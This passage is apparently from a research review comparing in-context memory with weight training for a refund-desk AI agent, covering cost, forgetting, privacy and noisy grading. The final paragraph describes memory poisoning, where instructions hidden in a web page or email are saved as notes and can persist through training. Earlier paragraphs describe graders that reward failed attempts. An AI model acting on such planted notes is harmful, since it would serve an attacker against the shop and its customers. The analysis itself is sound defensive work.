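| Inspection | People can read it | People can only test it | Inferred |
| Deletion | One note at a time | Usually a whole version | Mostly inferred |
| Privacy | May reveal stored text | May reveal memorised text | Inferred |
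| One bad score | Strong effect wherever the text is used | Usually diluted, but can affect any request | Inferred |

Training can be fast. In CLaaS, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and ran while the agent handled its next scenario, which took 30 to 60 seconds. But CLaaS waited for at least 32 examples before training, whereas a note can affect the next request.

The best evidence that learning in context needs less feedback than training the weights comes from GEPA. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results add little, because their context agent made as many attempts as the one trained with GRPO and could save the best of each 16 attempts. If an agent succeeds 13.4% of the time and its attempts are independent, 16 attempts will include a success about 90% of the time. An agent at a refund desk makes one attempt per customer, so at the same success rate it would have a success to save from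 only about one customer in seven, and its notes would accumulate much more slowly than in the experiment.

Whole attempts fill a prompt quickly. In xarray, when the harness saved the best attempt from every round and dropped the oldest ones to make room, the prompt covered an average of 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks. When it instead stopped adding attempts once the prompt was full, the prompt covered 3.2. Those few tasks were still enough to raise success from 13.4% to 35.6%. Training may catch up with context over longer periods. In the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as the others, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context policy.

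The format of the text also affects its running cost. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, adding 75,776 tokens to each of 100,000 requests would cost about $7,600, while adding a 500-token set of rules would cost $50. Reusing the computation for a fixed prompt can reduce this cost, but calling the model several times per request will increase it. An adapter adds no text to the prompt, but the shop must pay to train and test each new version.

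Neither route reliably prevents forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA greatly improved the model's financial answers, but almost all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage because GEPA had kept rewriting the same prompt. A searchable store should do better, since a new note about biology doesn't have to replace an old one about finance.

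Training can also make it harder for a model to learn something new. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, and its success on a later fact-checking task fell to about zero and stayed there. A model trained with their combined method learned fact-checking almost as well as the original model did. Its weights had changed less, probably because some of the lessons about mathematics were in the prompt instead.

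A manager can't find and delete a single rule in a LoRA adapter as they could in a store of notes, but they can easily remove the whole adapter or go back to last week's version. To remove what one customer taught the agent, the shop would normally have to go back to a version from before that customer's feedback and repeat the later training without it. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend separate adapters for separate purposes, so that a shop can switch one off without losing the others.

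None of these experiments measured privacy. At a refund desk, whole past attempts can include names, addresses and orders, which the agent might repeat to another customer. A general rule needn't contain these details. Training on the same attempts could leave personal details in the weights, where nobody can search for them. Keeping a separate store for each customer would reduce the risk, but then customers couldn't benefit from each other's corrections.

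The effect of a single bad score depends on what the system does with it. Suppose an agent can't do a certain task, and its grader wrongly approves 5% of failed attempts. In a round of 16 failures, the grader has a 56% chance of approving at least one. The context policy that did best in the experiment would save that attempt as a success and keep it in every later prompt, because it never removes what it has saved. A policy that did well with accurate graders could therefore be a poor choice with customer ratings.

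GRPO would also learn from the wrong approval. If one of the 16 failures gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is +0.94 and each of the others has −0.06, so the update strongly favours it. One round has a limited effect on the weights, and later tasks can correct a random error. But a systematic error could spread to requests unrelated to the original task.

Harrington and colleagues provide the closest evidence on noise. They trained models to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO made predictions worse for both past and future years, and GEPA also failed to learn anything useful for future years. The labels were correct but only weakly related to the reports, whereas a customer's rating can be wrong about the agent's work. The result raises concern about noisy ratings, but it doesn't show whether learning in the prompt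 or in the weights would handle them better.

Bad text can also enter a store without any rating. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent that saves notes automatically may save instructions hidden in a web page or an email. If each interaction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding such a note and nobody checks the notes, the chance of having at least one after 1,000 interactions is 63%. The shop could delete the note after finding it. But if the shop had also been training the agent on attempts made with that note in the prompt, the agent might still behave as the note instructed, because the training had changed its weights.
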